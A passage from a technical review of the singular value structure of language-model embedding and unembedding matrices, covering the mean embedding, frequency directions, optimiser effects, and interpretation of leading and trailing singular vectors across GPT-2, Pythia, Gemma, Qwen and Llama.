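With V = 50,000, √V is about 224, so if the average embedding has length 1, σ_1 is at least 224. Suppose that each coordinate also varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. This variation contributes about 0.1 × 224 = 22 along any direction, so the other singular values all lie near 22, and the first is about ten times larger.

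In this example, if d is 768, the scatter alone gives each embedding a length of about 2.8, so the average is a third as long as a typical embedding and holds less than 12% of the total squared length. It still makes the first singular value much larger than the rest, because the other 88% is divided among 768 directions. Two randomly chosen tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.12, which would be easy to overlook when comparing individual pairs.

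A large σ_1 can come from a large average, but it can also come from two groups of tokens on opposite sides of the origin, like the nouns and verbs in the second version of the four-token example. One can distinguish these cases by comparing σ_1 with √V |m| or by measuring the angle between v_1 and m. In GPT-2 small, v_1 and m are almost parallel, so the average explains the first direction. For Qwen and Gemma, the singular values alone aren't enough to tell whether the average explains it.

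### Token frequency along the first direction

The average is the same for every token, so it can't carry information about any of them. But tokens differ in how far they extend along v_1, and these differences seem to follow token frequency. Cancedda notes that the positions of Llama 2's output rows along their first singular vector are "highly representative of token frequency", but doesn't give a correlation. Llama 2 has separate input and output matrices, so this observation applies only to W_U.

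A frequency direction is useful at the output, where changing the final vector's component along v_1 changes each token's logit in proportion to its score in u_1. If frequent tokens lie at one end of the direction, the model can raise all their logits at once by changing that one component, which is a sensible default when the context provides little information about the next token.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that most of the models they studied do something like this. They ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for coordinates of the final vector that were extreme for at least half of the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38, out of several thousand. In Pythia-12B, setting its 36 extreme coordinates to zero cut next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different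 tokens predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only those 36, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, including " the" for 15,272 passages. Entries of W_U in many of these coordinates also correlated with token frequency, which was rare elsewhere in the matrix.

Five of the eight models followed this pattern. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost almost no accuracy without their extreme coordinates, and a Stable LM model lost accuracy but predicted fewer distinct tokens instead of more. Because the tests removed coordinates rather than singular directions, they support the idea of a frequency default in the output layer more than any particular interpretation of v_1.

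GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so its spectrum describes both. The evidence for a frequency direction in this matrix is less direct. Common tokens tend to have shorter embeddings, and the longest and shortest embeddings tend to have extreme components along v_1. Coordinate 138 of the residual stream contributes heavily to v_1 and follows token frequency in web text, with some odd exceptions such as fragments of curly quotation marks. The learned normalization weights amplify this coordinate before many of the feed-forward layers, so those layers probably use it. But embedding length and coordinate 138 are only somewhat correlated, and GPT-2 may store frequency in several overlapping ways.

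### How training moves the rows together

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He et al., 2019) traced the shared direction to the softmax. At each position, training pulls the correct token's output row towards the final vector h and pushes all the other rows away. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every position pushes its row away from h. If the final vectors lean towards one side of the space, these pushes add up instead of cancelling, and the rare tokens' rows all drift in the same direction.

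They proved this for the extreme case of a token that never occurs, with everything else in the model held fixed. If some direction has a negative dot product with every final vector, the loss keeps falling however far the token's row moves along that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the region enclosed by the final vectors does not contain the origin.

LayerNorm nearly guarantees this. It first produces coordinates z_1, …, z_d that add up to zero, and then turns each one into g_i z_i + b_i, where g_i and b_i are learned. Now take the dot product of the result with the fixed vector (1/g_1, …, 1/g_d):

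(z_1 + … + z_d) + (b_1/g_1 + … + b_d/g_d) = b_1/g_1 + … + b_d/g_d

The z terms vanish, so every final vector has the same dot product with this fixed vector. All the final vectors lie on one side of the origin unless the sum on the right is zero.

This part of the proof doesn't apply to Llama 2, which uses RMSNorm and so neither subtracts an average nor adds a constant. Llama 2's output matrix still has one dominant singular value, so LayerNorm can't be the general explanation. The model's final vectors might lean to one side for another reason, such as a permanent component for frequent tokens.

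To test a remedy, Gao and colleagues penalized the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings. A few singular values had dominated the spectrum of a tied translation model, and the penalty made it more even. English-to-German translation quality rose from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU. The sum of these cosines depends only on the average of the embeddings after each is scaled to length 1, so the penalty directly shrinks that average. The experiment confirms that shrinking the average flattens the spectrum, but it doesn't test whether the softmax created the average. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the degeneration can still occur under certain conditions despite the penalty.

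The softmax argument also has a gap, which *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) pointed out. Each incorrect token's row moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that token, and the correct token's row moves towards h in proportion to one minus its probability. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, the pushes are +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h. The pushes always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never moves the average row, even though it moves individual rows.

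Most language models, however, train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this average and found it roughly proportional to token frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times larger relative to its gradient. If the three tokens above had multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, their moves would be +0.5h, −0.6h and −0.8h, which add up to −0.9h, so the average embedding would move away from h. If successive final vectors share a component, these moves accumulate, and the rarest tokens move furthest. That would also explain why positions along the shared direction correlate with token frequency.

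Their test was to change the optimiser. Coupled Adam replaces each token's running average with the mean over the whole vocabulary, so that all rows take equally scaled steps. They also trained some models with plain gradient descent (SGD, with momentum) for the embeddings alone. All the models had about 50,000 tokens in their vocabularies, so multiplying the length of the average by 224 gives the lower bound on σ_1:

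| Model and training text | Optimiser for embeddings | Length of average, \|m\| | As a share of the mean row length | σ_1 at least | σ_1/σ_d | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B tokens | Adam | 2.14 | 0.82 | 480 | About 330 | 3.03 |
| 125M, 20B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.11 | 0.03 | 25 | About 59 | 2.97 |
| 125M, 20B tokens | SGD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | About 14 | 3.00 |
| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.96 | 0.41 | 215 | About 200 | 2.131 |
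| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.49 | 0.14 | 110 | About 67 | 2.129 |

In the smaller model, the average row almost disappears when Coupled Adam replaces Adam, which removes the optimiser's bias towards rare tokens. This is good evidence that the bias causes the large average, because nothing else in training changed and each result is the mean of three runs. The correlation between token frequency and row length also reverses, from −0.66 under Adam, where common tokens have short rows as in GPT-2, to 0.77 under Coupled Adam.

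In the larger model, Coupled Adam only halves the average. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that weight tying causes the remainder, because the shared matrix also receives gradients as the input embedding, and those need not add up to zero.

Even in the models whose mean embedding is close to zero, σ_1 is between 14 and 59 times σ_d, while the ratio would be about 1.3 for a random matrix of GPT-2's shape. A large mean embedding can explain why σ_1 is so much larger than the other singular values, but something else must cause the spread among the others.

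### What happens in an untied input matrix

Both explanations concern gradients at the output layer, so they apply to W_U. They reach W_E only when the two are the same matrix.

The gradients on the rows of W_U sum to zero because adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The same shift in W_E does change the loss, so its row gradients need not cancel, even under plain gradient descent. However, an untied input row gets no gradient from text that doesn't contain its token, so W_E has no equivalent of the softmax gradient, which updates the rows of thousands of absent tokens at once.

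In tied models, the output side has more influence than the input side on the shared matrix. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in the first 1,000 training steps of OLMo-1B, the shared matrix received much larger gradients from the output side. Scaling up the input gradients made the finished matrix less like an output matrix. This supports the view that a tied W_E gets its shared direction mainly from its use at the output.

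They also tracked the input and output matrices of an untied OLMo-1B during training. By step 20,000, the average cosine similarity between the rows and their starting values was 0.56 for the output matrix and 0.87 for the input matrix. After 10,000 steps, the lengths of the input rows were still mostly between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of the token's frequency.

An untied W_E could still have a shared direction at that stage, even with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to its starting point. A vector with that similarity has a new component, perpendicular to its starting point, of about 0.49 times its length. If this component were the same for every token, the average row would be about half as long as a typical row and would account for about a quarter of the total squared length. By the bound above, that would be enough for a very large first singular value. The actual share is probably much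 lower, since tokens move partly in their own directions.

The untied W_E of Llama 2 13B also has a leading direction, but it is much weaker than the one in W_U. The explanations above, based on the softmax and Adam's scaling of rare tokens, don't account for it. It could be a modest average across tokens that gives the layers a useful constant input, or a real division among tokens. Centring the matrix would help distinguish these possibilities.

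*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) states more firmly that the shift comes from the output embeddings and not the input ones, citing the Coupled Adam analysis and work by Machina and Mercer. But the Coupled Adam analysis assumed tied matrices and counted only the output gradients, so it shows that the output layer can cause a shift without ruling out a contribution from the input side. GPT-2 gives some reason to doubt that the output layer is the only cause. Its average embedding is concentrated in the coordinates that also carry information about a token's position in the text, and token embeddings vary less than usual in those coordinates. An explanation based only on the output doesn't predict this overlap, and nobody seems to have explained it.

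### Is a dominant direction inevitable?

A set of vectors is anisotropic when it favours some directions over others. In 2024, two papers reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether transformers must be anisotropic. In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models are less anisotropic than similar models. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, they attributed this to Pythia's untied embeddings. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should avoid the rare-token effect, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. They argued that anisotropy might come from the architecture itself.

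The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Godey and colleagues studied hidden representations, which are the vectors the model's layers produce. Layers can add a common vector to the residual stream even if the input embeddings average to zero, so anisotropy deeper in the network is weak evidence about W_E. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) continues the debate by examining Pythia, EuroBERT and SmolLM2 at checkpoints during training instead of only at the end.

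The optimiser experiments suggest that a good model doesn't need a large average embedding. The smaller models trained with Coupled Adam had almost no shared average, and after the longest runs they predicted text at least as well as those trained with Adam. However, when the 1.3B and 2.6B models were trained on a quarter as much text, Coupled Adam gave slightly worse losses than Adam (2.273 against 2.257 for the 2.6B model). Each experiment with these larger models was run only once.

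Removing the average embedding doesn't make the embeddings evenly spread. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic around their average, but whether this is true depends on the measure. A popular measure sums exp(c · w_t) over all token embeddings w_t for each singular direction c, then divides the smallest sum by the largest. When the dot products are small, the exponential is nearly linear, so the result depends mostly on the average embedding. One of the Coupled Adam models scores 0.98 out of 1 on this measure, even though its largest singular value is about 15 times its smallest.

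### Removing the average and the top directions

Mu and Viswanath proposed removing the shared direction in *All-but-the-Top* (2018), before current language models, for pretrained word vectors such as GloVe. They subtracted the average from every vector and then deleted the components along a few top directions, which improved results on word similarity tests.

The average affects such tests because it makes unrelated words look alike. In the 125M model trained with Adam, the average is 0.82 times as long as a typical row, so two unrelated tokens would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.82², or 0.67. This leaves less of the scale to reflect differences in meaning. On four benchmarks of word similarity and relatedness, that model's cosines had an average correlation of 0.05 with the reference scores, compared with 0.57 for the Coupled Adam version. In the 2.6B model, Coupled Adam improved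 the correlation less, from 0.54 to 0.67.

In a working model, subtracting the average row from W_U leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Deleting the component along the first singular direction, v_1, is riskier because it removes a different amount from each row, including the differences between frequent and rare tokens. If v_1 encodes a default preference for frequent tokens, as it seems to in Llama 2, the model would lose that preference.

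Subtracting m from W_U can also help during training. A large average can raise or lower all the logits together, which should cancel in the softmax but in practice causes rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 gives 0.091. They subtracted m from W_U after every training step and trained models at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. For their largest untied model, with 221 million parameters, the average increase in test loss from a badly chosen learning rate fell from 0.412 to 0.061. In a tied model, the subtraction also shifts every input, so it can change the model's predictions, but they report that it works there too.

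Researchers have also used the shared direction to find under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in the training text. This can happen when developers build the tokeniser and train the model on different text. GPT-2 has a cluster of candidates with very similar embeddings, including product-page code and names of dragons from a mobile game. The softmax argument predicts a cluster like this. Two tokens that never occur receive nearly the same pushes throughout training, so Gao and colleagues expect their rows to end up close together.

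Land and Bartolo (2024) search for under-trained tokens by comparing rows of the output embedding matrix with the average row of tokens known to be unused. If all rows share a large mean, every row somewhat resembles that reference. Subtracting this shared mean, or removing the first singular direction, makes under-trained tokens easier to separate from ordinary ones.

For an untied W_E, the usual sign that a token never occurred in training is a short row, because weight decay, which shrinks the row, is the only thing that changes it. A short row doesn't prove that the token never occurred, though. Weight decay leaves a row's direction unchanged, but the shortest rows in Quemy's two Pythia models had turned almost completely away from their starting directions, so most of those tokens must have received gradient updates. A search based on length alone would flag many tokens that the model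 has seen.

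## What do the other leading singular vectors represent?

The first singular direction mostly follows the average embedding and token frequency, so differences between kinds of token appear mainly in the directions after it. In the models examined so far, the clearest of these directions reflect a token's written form, such as whether it begins with a space, has capital letters or belongs to a particular script. Grammar and meaning are also present, but usually spread over several directions.

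### Reading a direction through its tokens

To interpret direction v_i, a researcher sorts the vocabulary by the scores u_i(t) and looks for a property that tokens at one end have and tokens at the other end lack. The sign of the scores is arbitrary, so a researcher who looked at only one end of a direction that separates nouns from verbs could call it a "noun direction" or a "verb direction", depending on the end. Two separate peaks in the distribution of scores suggest that the direction divides the whole vocabulary, while a single peak with a few extreme tokens suggests that it concerns only a small group.

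In GPT-2 small, for example, plotting every token's position along the second and third singular vectors gives two clusters, one of tokens that begin with a space (" cat") and one of tokens that don't ("cat"). This distinction is useful to a language model because a token without a leading space usually continues a word or follows punctuation.

The difference between the two clusters also correlates with the average embedding, so tokens with an initial space tend to have shorter embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output. If we skip all the layers and multiply the embeddings directly by this matrix, some tokens with an initial space give the highest logit to the version without the space. For example, if " cat" has length 1, "cat" has length 1.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, then the dot product of " cat" with "cat" is 1.35, while its dot product with itself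 is 1.

### Token lists from three models

Miyashita applied this method to the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, taking the 20 highest-scoring tokens on each of the first 30 directions. To measure how closely each group of tokens clusters, the paper defines a Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS), which is the average cosine similarity between the rows of all pairs of tokens in the group:

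VCS(i) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × the sum, over all pairs a < b, of cos(w_a, w_b)

Here k is the number of tokens, so 20 tokens give 190 pairs. A score of 1 means all the rows point the same way. The table below numbers the directions from 1, whereas Miyashita numbers them from 0.

| Model | Mean VCS | Highest VCS | Direction with the highest VCS | Typical tokens there | Same matrix as W_E? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
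| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1st | Punctuation, "and", "the" | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.88 | 5th | English words spelled with a long s, such as "itſelf" | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | 0.64 | 8th | Korean characters | Very likely |

The long s (ſ) is a form of the letter s that printers used before the nineteenth century. Gemma also has directions for French plural adjectives (the 3rd, with a VCS of 0.61) and for adverbs such as "Ironically" and "inevitably" (the 15th, 0.28). Korean characters dominate several of Qwen's directions, with scores above 0.6. Most of Qwen's other directions score below 0.25 and mix unrelated languages and subjects. Miyashita left the Qwen token lists out of the paper because some contain vocabulary judged unfit to publish, but researchers can request them for verification or safety research.

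Miyashita often gives the GPT-OSS directions semantic labels, but many of the token lists can be described more simply by how the tokens are written. The tokens listed for the 8th direction, labelled "formal specification vocabulary", are all in capital letters. They include " INTERNAL", " VALID" and " RESULT", but also " SOME" and " MULT". Those listed for the 3rd, described as "attribute and category nouns", are all capitalised and begin with a space. They include " Colours" and " Batteries" alongside fragments such as " Frequ" and " Perman". The 4th has capitalised words without the space, such as "Including" and "Multiple". Other directions group tokens that start with an underscore or a hyphen. These patterns resemble GPT-2's space clusters more than groups of related concepts.

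### Problems with the token lists

Miyashita's code prints only the tokens with the highest scores, so its lists leave out the tokens at the other end of each direction. This is a particular problem for the first direction, where most tokens can have scores of the same sign. In GPT-2 small, one computation gave every token a negative score, so sorting from highest to lowest would have put the tokens with the smallest component along the average embedding at the top. The lists for the first directions of Gemma and GPT-OSS could therefore show either the most or the least extreme tokens.

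The VCS has a different weakness, which is that even unrelated tokens have a positive cosine similarity when all rows share a large average. This baseline similarity is roughly equal to the average row's share of the total squared length. Miyashita doesn't report it, but other figures in the paper give an upper bound on it.

For each token, the paper adds up the absolute coordinates |w_t · v_i| over all the singular directions. The mean of this sum is 58.58 in Gemma, 29.23 in Qwen and 9.95 in GPT-OSS. A vector in d dimensions whose absolute coordinates add up to L has a squared length of at least L²/d, so Gemma's 256,000 rows of 2,304 dimensions have a total squared length of at least 256,000 × 58.58²/2,304, or about 381,000. The first direction contributes 409.66², or about 168,000, which is at most 44% of the total. The same calculation gives at most 22% for Qwen and 7% for GPT-OSS.

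The three models rank in the same order by these ceilings as by their mean VCS values of 0.39, 0.25 and 0.14, so part of the difference between them may come from the size of the average row rather than the coherence of their directions. But Gemma's best score of 0.88 is far above its ceiling, so the long-s tokens form a tight cluster. Centring the matrix before computing the cosines would remove most of the uncertainty.

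The reported scores also vary within the paper. GPT-OSS's first direction has a VCS of 0.30 in the main results and 0.41 in the detailed lists. The detailed lists show 15 tokens instead of 20, which might explain the difference.

Even a tight cluster of tokens may not have its own singular direction. In Gemma, "itſelf", "Monſieur" and four other long-s tokens appear in the lists for the 1st, 5th and 6th directions, and long-s spellings also appear in the 17th and 20th. The centre of the cluster probably lies at an angle to these directions and has a component on each, since singular directions are perpendicular by construction and so can't be several versions of one "long-s direction".

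Miyashita infers from the long-s cluster that Gemma's training text includes a large volume of digitised historical documents. The tokeniser's training text probably included some, or these tokens would not be in the vocabulary. But each row of the embedding matrix is counted once in computing the singular values, however often its token occurs, so a large singular value isn't evidence of frequent use.

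The cluster might even mean the opposite, because rarely used tokens can drift together during training, as GPT-2's under-trained tokens did. Gemma's other leading directions contain strings such as "GEBURTSDATUM" (German for "date of birth"), "RegressionTest" and "parsedMessage", which look like leftovers from databases and program code. Miyashita doesn't test either explanation, but counting these tokens in the training text would help decide between them.

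### Why co-occurrence produces such directions

Researchers used SVD to find topics in text long before transformers. In 1990, latent semantic analysis applied it to a table of which words occur in which documents. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg connected word2vec, which learns word vectors by predicting nearby words, to factorising a table of word co-occurrences. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) makes a similar argument for language models.

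Their table has one row per word and one column per context, where a context is the text before the word to be predicted. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then centre the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries.

The model never builds this table. But it computes its logits as a product W_U H, where each column of H is the final vector for one context, and training must raise the logits of words that follow a context above those of words that don't. If the centred table has the decomposition P D Qᵀ, the two learned matrices approach, apart from an overall scale,

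W_U ≈ P D^(1/2) R and H ≈ Rᵀ D^(1/2) Qᵀ

where R represents an arbitrary choice of orientation. The left singular vectors of W_U are then the left singular vectors of the table, and its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the table's. Words that follow the same contexts get the same embedding.

Take four words and two contexts. "Cat" and "dog" follow "She fed the", while "stock" and "bond" follow "She sold the". Each column of the original table has two ones and two zeros, so its average is ½, and centring gives:

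| Word | "She fed the" | "She sold the" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | ½ | −½ |
| dog | ½ | −½ |
| stock | −½ | ½ |
| bond | −½ | ½ |

The second column is the negative of the first, so only one singular value is above zero. The squares of the eight entries add up to 2, so this singular value is √2. Doubling the table to give entries of +1 and −1 would double the singular value to √8. The matching left singular vector is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates the pets from the investments. The model had no topic labels, so this split comes only from which words follow which contexts.

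If we now add one context that only "cat" follows and another that only "dog" follows, the centred table has two non-zero singular values, √2.5 ≈ 1.58 and 1. The first left singular vector is the same as before. The second is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), which separates "cat" from "dog" and is zero for the other two words. The embeddings' singular values are the square roots of these, 1.26 and 1, so they are closer together than the table's.

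The singular value of a distinction depends on how many contexts involve it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyze a case in which each context has only one possible next word, and half the words follow R times as many contexts as the rest. Distinctions among the common words have singular value √R, the distinction between common and rare words has singular value √((R + 1)/2), and distinctions among the rare words have singular value 1. With R = 10, these values are 3.16, 2.35 and 1.

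### Stronger patterns first

The same theory predicts the order in which a model learns the directions. For a simplified loss based on squared errors, with initial weights of size e^(−δ), the fraction of direction i that the model has learned by time t is

a_i(t) = 1 / (1 + (σ_i e^(2δ) − 1) e^(−2σ_i t))

where σ_i is a singular value of the table. The fraction stays near zero and then rises sharply at about t = δ/σ_i, so directions with larger singular values appear sooner. In the example with four contexts, the model would separate pets from investments in about 63% of the time it takes to separate cats from dogs.

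Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 it could distinguish animals from plants, and it learned finer categories such as "lives in water" between epochs 40 and 200. This order fits the theory, but broad categories might be easier to learn for other reasons. In a more direct test, a small simulation with the squared-error loss, they reweighted the contexts so that all the singular values became equal, and the directions then appeared at the same time.

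*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found a similar order in older, recurrent language models, which learned parts of speech before topics. This is consistent with grammatical patterns producing larger singular values than topics do, but the paper compared the models' internal representations, not the singular values of a co-occurrence table.

The theory simplifies real training. It allows context vectors to take any value, although in a real model the transformer has to compute them. The table records whether a word follows a context but not how often. The main result also requires at least as many dimensions as words, while GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens. With fewer dimensions, Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model to keep the directions with the largest singular values, as a three-dimensional toy model did.

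The result also concerns the output matrix, so it applies directly to W_E only in tied models. A transformer with no layers suggests what to expect from an untied W_E. Its only context is the current token, and that token's context vector is its row in W_E. The left singular vectors of W_E would then group tokens by the words that follow them, while those of W_U would group tokens by the words that come before. In a deeper model, the layers combine many embeddings before the model predicts the next token, so the singular vectors of W_E depend less directly on which words follow each token.

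### One direction or several?

Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that individual directions usually lack an obvious meaning in more realistic text, unlike in the toy example. They built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and from Wikipedia articles, and the top words on individual directions had no clear theme.

Combining directions worked better. Each group contained words whose scores on the first five to seven directions had the same pattern of signs, such as (+, +, −, +, −). In the children's stories, words with positive scores on the first two directions were verbs. The third direction then separated past tense from present tense, and the fifth helped separate "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs. The Wikipedia table gave groups of months, numbers and units. Combining four to six directions also gave interpretable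 groups in GPT-2's own matrix.

These results are suggestive, but the test was lenient. Six directions give up to 64 groups, and the researchers judged the groups by eye. For the two small datasets, they chose the number of directions that gave the most interpretable groups, and they did not compare the results with groups from random directions. They also don't mention centring GPT-2's matrix. If they left it uncentred, nearly all tokens would have the same sign on the first direction, and four directions would give about 8 useful groups instead of 16.

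Running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the same few scores again produced groups of past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers. K-means depends only on the distances between words, which don't change when the directions are rotated among themselves. The groups therefore seem to belong to the space that the leading directions span, whichever directions we choose within it.

SVD does not necessarily give each property its own direction, because its directions must be perpendicular and properties of words often overlap. Proper names, for example, are usually capitalised, so the directions for "name" and "capitalised" are unlikely to be perpendicular, and SVD would return mixtures of the two.

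He and colleagues described the Pythia and OLMo-2 output matrices with sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, called features, that need not be perpendicular, and it approximates each row by combining only a few of them. On average, a row used 1.17% to 2.26% of the features, and the dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variation in the rows across training. In Pythia, PCA needed far more components for the same fit.

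Each feature is active for only some tokens, so it identifies a group of tokens as well as a direction. But He et al. cite evidence that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, whereas SVD always gives the same answer if the singular values are distinct.

A stricter interpretation of singular directions could include controls like those in their tests of word categories. They trained classifiers to recognise 35 categories from two-thirds of the output rows, tested them on the rest, and checked whether token frequency, length, spacing or row length could explain the results. Miyashita's lists have no such controls, and spacing and capitalisation are the obvious alternative explanations for many of the semantic labels.

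### A power law from token frequencies

The power law that Huang and colleagues derive from token frequencies applies to the embeddings in a sample of text, not to W_E. Their derivation begins with a weighted sum over the vocabulary:

C = p_1 w_1 w_1ᵀ + p_2 w_2 w_2ᵀ + … + p_V w_V w_Vᵀ

Here p_k is the probability of the k-th most common token. Huang and colleagues assume that p_k is proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1, and that every embedding w_k has length 1. If the embeddings were exactly perpendicular, the eigenvalues of C would equal the probabilities p_k. Huang and colleagues instead assume cosine similarities of about 1/√d and show that these shift each eigenvalue by at most about 1/√d, so the shift disappears as d grows. In a sample of N tokens, the singular values are √N times the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the leading ones fall off as k^(−α/2). Beyond a certain rank,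 the predicted values level off.

In this theory, the k-th direction is the embedding of the k-th most common token. The theory has no directions for topics or grammar, because it assumes that token embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so similar words can't have similar vectors. Huang and colleagues call the power law a requirement for encoding meaning, but their proof doesn't show that it is one.

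The guarantee is also weak for real models. In GPT-2, 1/√d is 0.036, so the bound is of little use for tokens that make up less than 3.6% of the text, which includes almost every token.

They use the power law to study training with 4-bit numbers. Rounding adds an error with the same maximum size for every singular value, so it can distort small values proportionally more than large ones. In the feed-forward blocks of a small GPT-2, they measured distortion of about 2% to 5% among the largest 30% of singular values, rising towards 18% among the smaller ones. Rounding also flattened the spectrum, raising the stable rank from 2.52 to 2.71.

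By step 100, the effect had reversed, with a stable rank of 1.00 in the 4-bit model and 1.08 in the 16-bit model. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse, but a single direction dominates in both models. Their measurements don't show whether 4-bit training preserves the leading directions of W_E.

### Do different models share the same directions?

The closest available evidence comes from Miyashita, who decomposed the embeddings of the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, which had only been pretrained, and of the versions later trained to follow instructions. In Gemma, the token lists were unchanged and the VCS of every direction moved by less than 0.003. In Qwen, several lists changed completely. For example, the 2nd direction's list contained brackets in the base model (VCS 0.33) and words from several languages in the instruction-trained model (VCS 0.23).

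Miyashita concludes that instruction training reorganised Qwen's output matrix, but a sign flip could produce the same result. If the brackets are at one end of the direction and the multilingual words at the other, a tiny change in the weights could make the SVD routine return the opposite sign, and the printed list would then show the other end. Qwen's singular values are also close together after the first, so a small update could rotate neighbouring directions into each other. Printing both ends and comparing whole groups of directions would show whether training reorganised the matrix.

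Even perfect agreement between two versions would show only that later training did not change the directions. No published study seems to have compared embedding directions between models trained separately on the same text. The co-occurrence theory gives some reason to expect agreement, because the co-occurrence table depends only on the text. Separate runs should then produce similar left singular vectors wherever the singular values are well apart. Their right singular vectors could be entirely different, because the orientation R can differ between runs, so a comparison would need to use the token scores.

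## What do the trailing singular vectors represent?

Lists of high-scoring tokens reveal little about the trailing directions, because closely spaced singular values make the lists unstable and tokens differ little along these directions. Researchers have learned more by studying which other parts of a model write to or read from these directions. They have found information about position in the text, a control on the model's confidence, and a signal that absorbs unneeded attention. Most of these findings concern W_U, so they apply directly to W_E only in tied models.

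### Three explanations of a small singular value

A direction can have a small singular value because the architecture makes it useless. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1)/√d. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (8, 6, 7) both become (1, −1, 0). Every layer of a GPT-style model applies this step to its input from the residual stream, so an embedding's component along the all-ones direction has no effect on the output. An untied W_E therefore receives no gradient along this direction, and weight decay can shrink the component left by random initialization.

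A direction can also be left over from random initialization. If training never used it, the tokens' positions along it would still be their initial random values, and its singular value would look small only because others had grown.

Finally, training can reduce the differences between token embeddings along a direction that the model uses for something else. Suppose a layer stores a signal of +1 or −1 along that direction. Later layers can easily separate the signal from the token embedding if the embeddings differ by only 0.1 there, but not if they differ by about 1.

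These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Singular value | Direction | Effect of changing the residual stream along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the architecture | Any size in the raw matrix, but zero once a researcher deletes the same component | The all-ones vector | None |
| Left over from the random start | Within the range for a random matrix, apart from weight decay | Tokens keep the relative positions they had before training | Nothing specific |
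| Kept clear for another use | Below the random range | Other parts of the model write to it or read from it | Something specific, such as a change in confidence |

The architecture can account for only one direction, and only in models with LayerNorm. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, confirmed this using only the models' outputs. They sent each model more random prompts than its number of dimensions, d, and stacked the lists of logits into a matrix. Every list comes from a d-dimensional final vector, so at most d singular values of this matrix can be clearly above zero. Subtracting the average list cancels the constant that LayerNorm adds, and the number of large singular values then falls by one in GPT-2 and Pythia, but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm.

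Qwen3 and Gemma 2 also use RMSNorm, so the subtraction can't explain any of their trailing directions.

### Is the tail left over from the random start?

Weight decay shrinks all unused directions by the same factor, so their singular values should stay close together. In an embedding matrix of GPT-2's shape, the largest of these values would be at most about 1.28 times the smallest. A sharp drop within the tail would therefore need another explanation.

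Huang and colleagues model the tail of their theoretical spectrum as white noise. White noise is equally strong in every direction, so the individual singular vectors in the tail would have no meaning. But their theory is about a sample of text, not W_E.

Staats and colleagues found that the singular vectors with the smallest singular values also align with a layer's inputs in some matrices. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the cosine similarity with the closest input direction exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance, and was much lower in between. Pythia's feed-forward matrices also showed structure at both ends, as did two of the three types of feed-forward matrix in Llama-3.1-8B. In contrast, the matrices that write attention results back to the residual stream mostly looked random.

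In a middle layer of Pythia, the singular vectors with large singular values lined up with the inputs within the first 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest values did so only in the later stages of training.

Staats and colleagues also removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased the prediction error more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning on a question-answering task had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. They infer that fine-tuning relies on the directions with the smallest singular values and suggest that safety training might too, though they did not test this.

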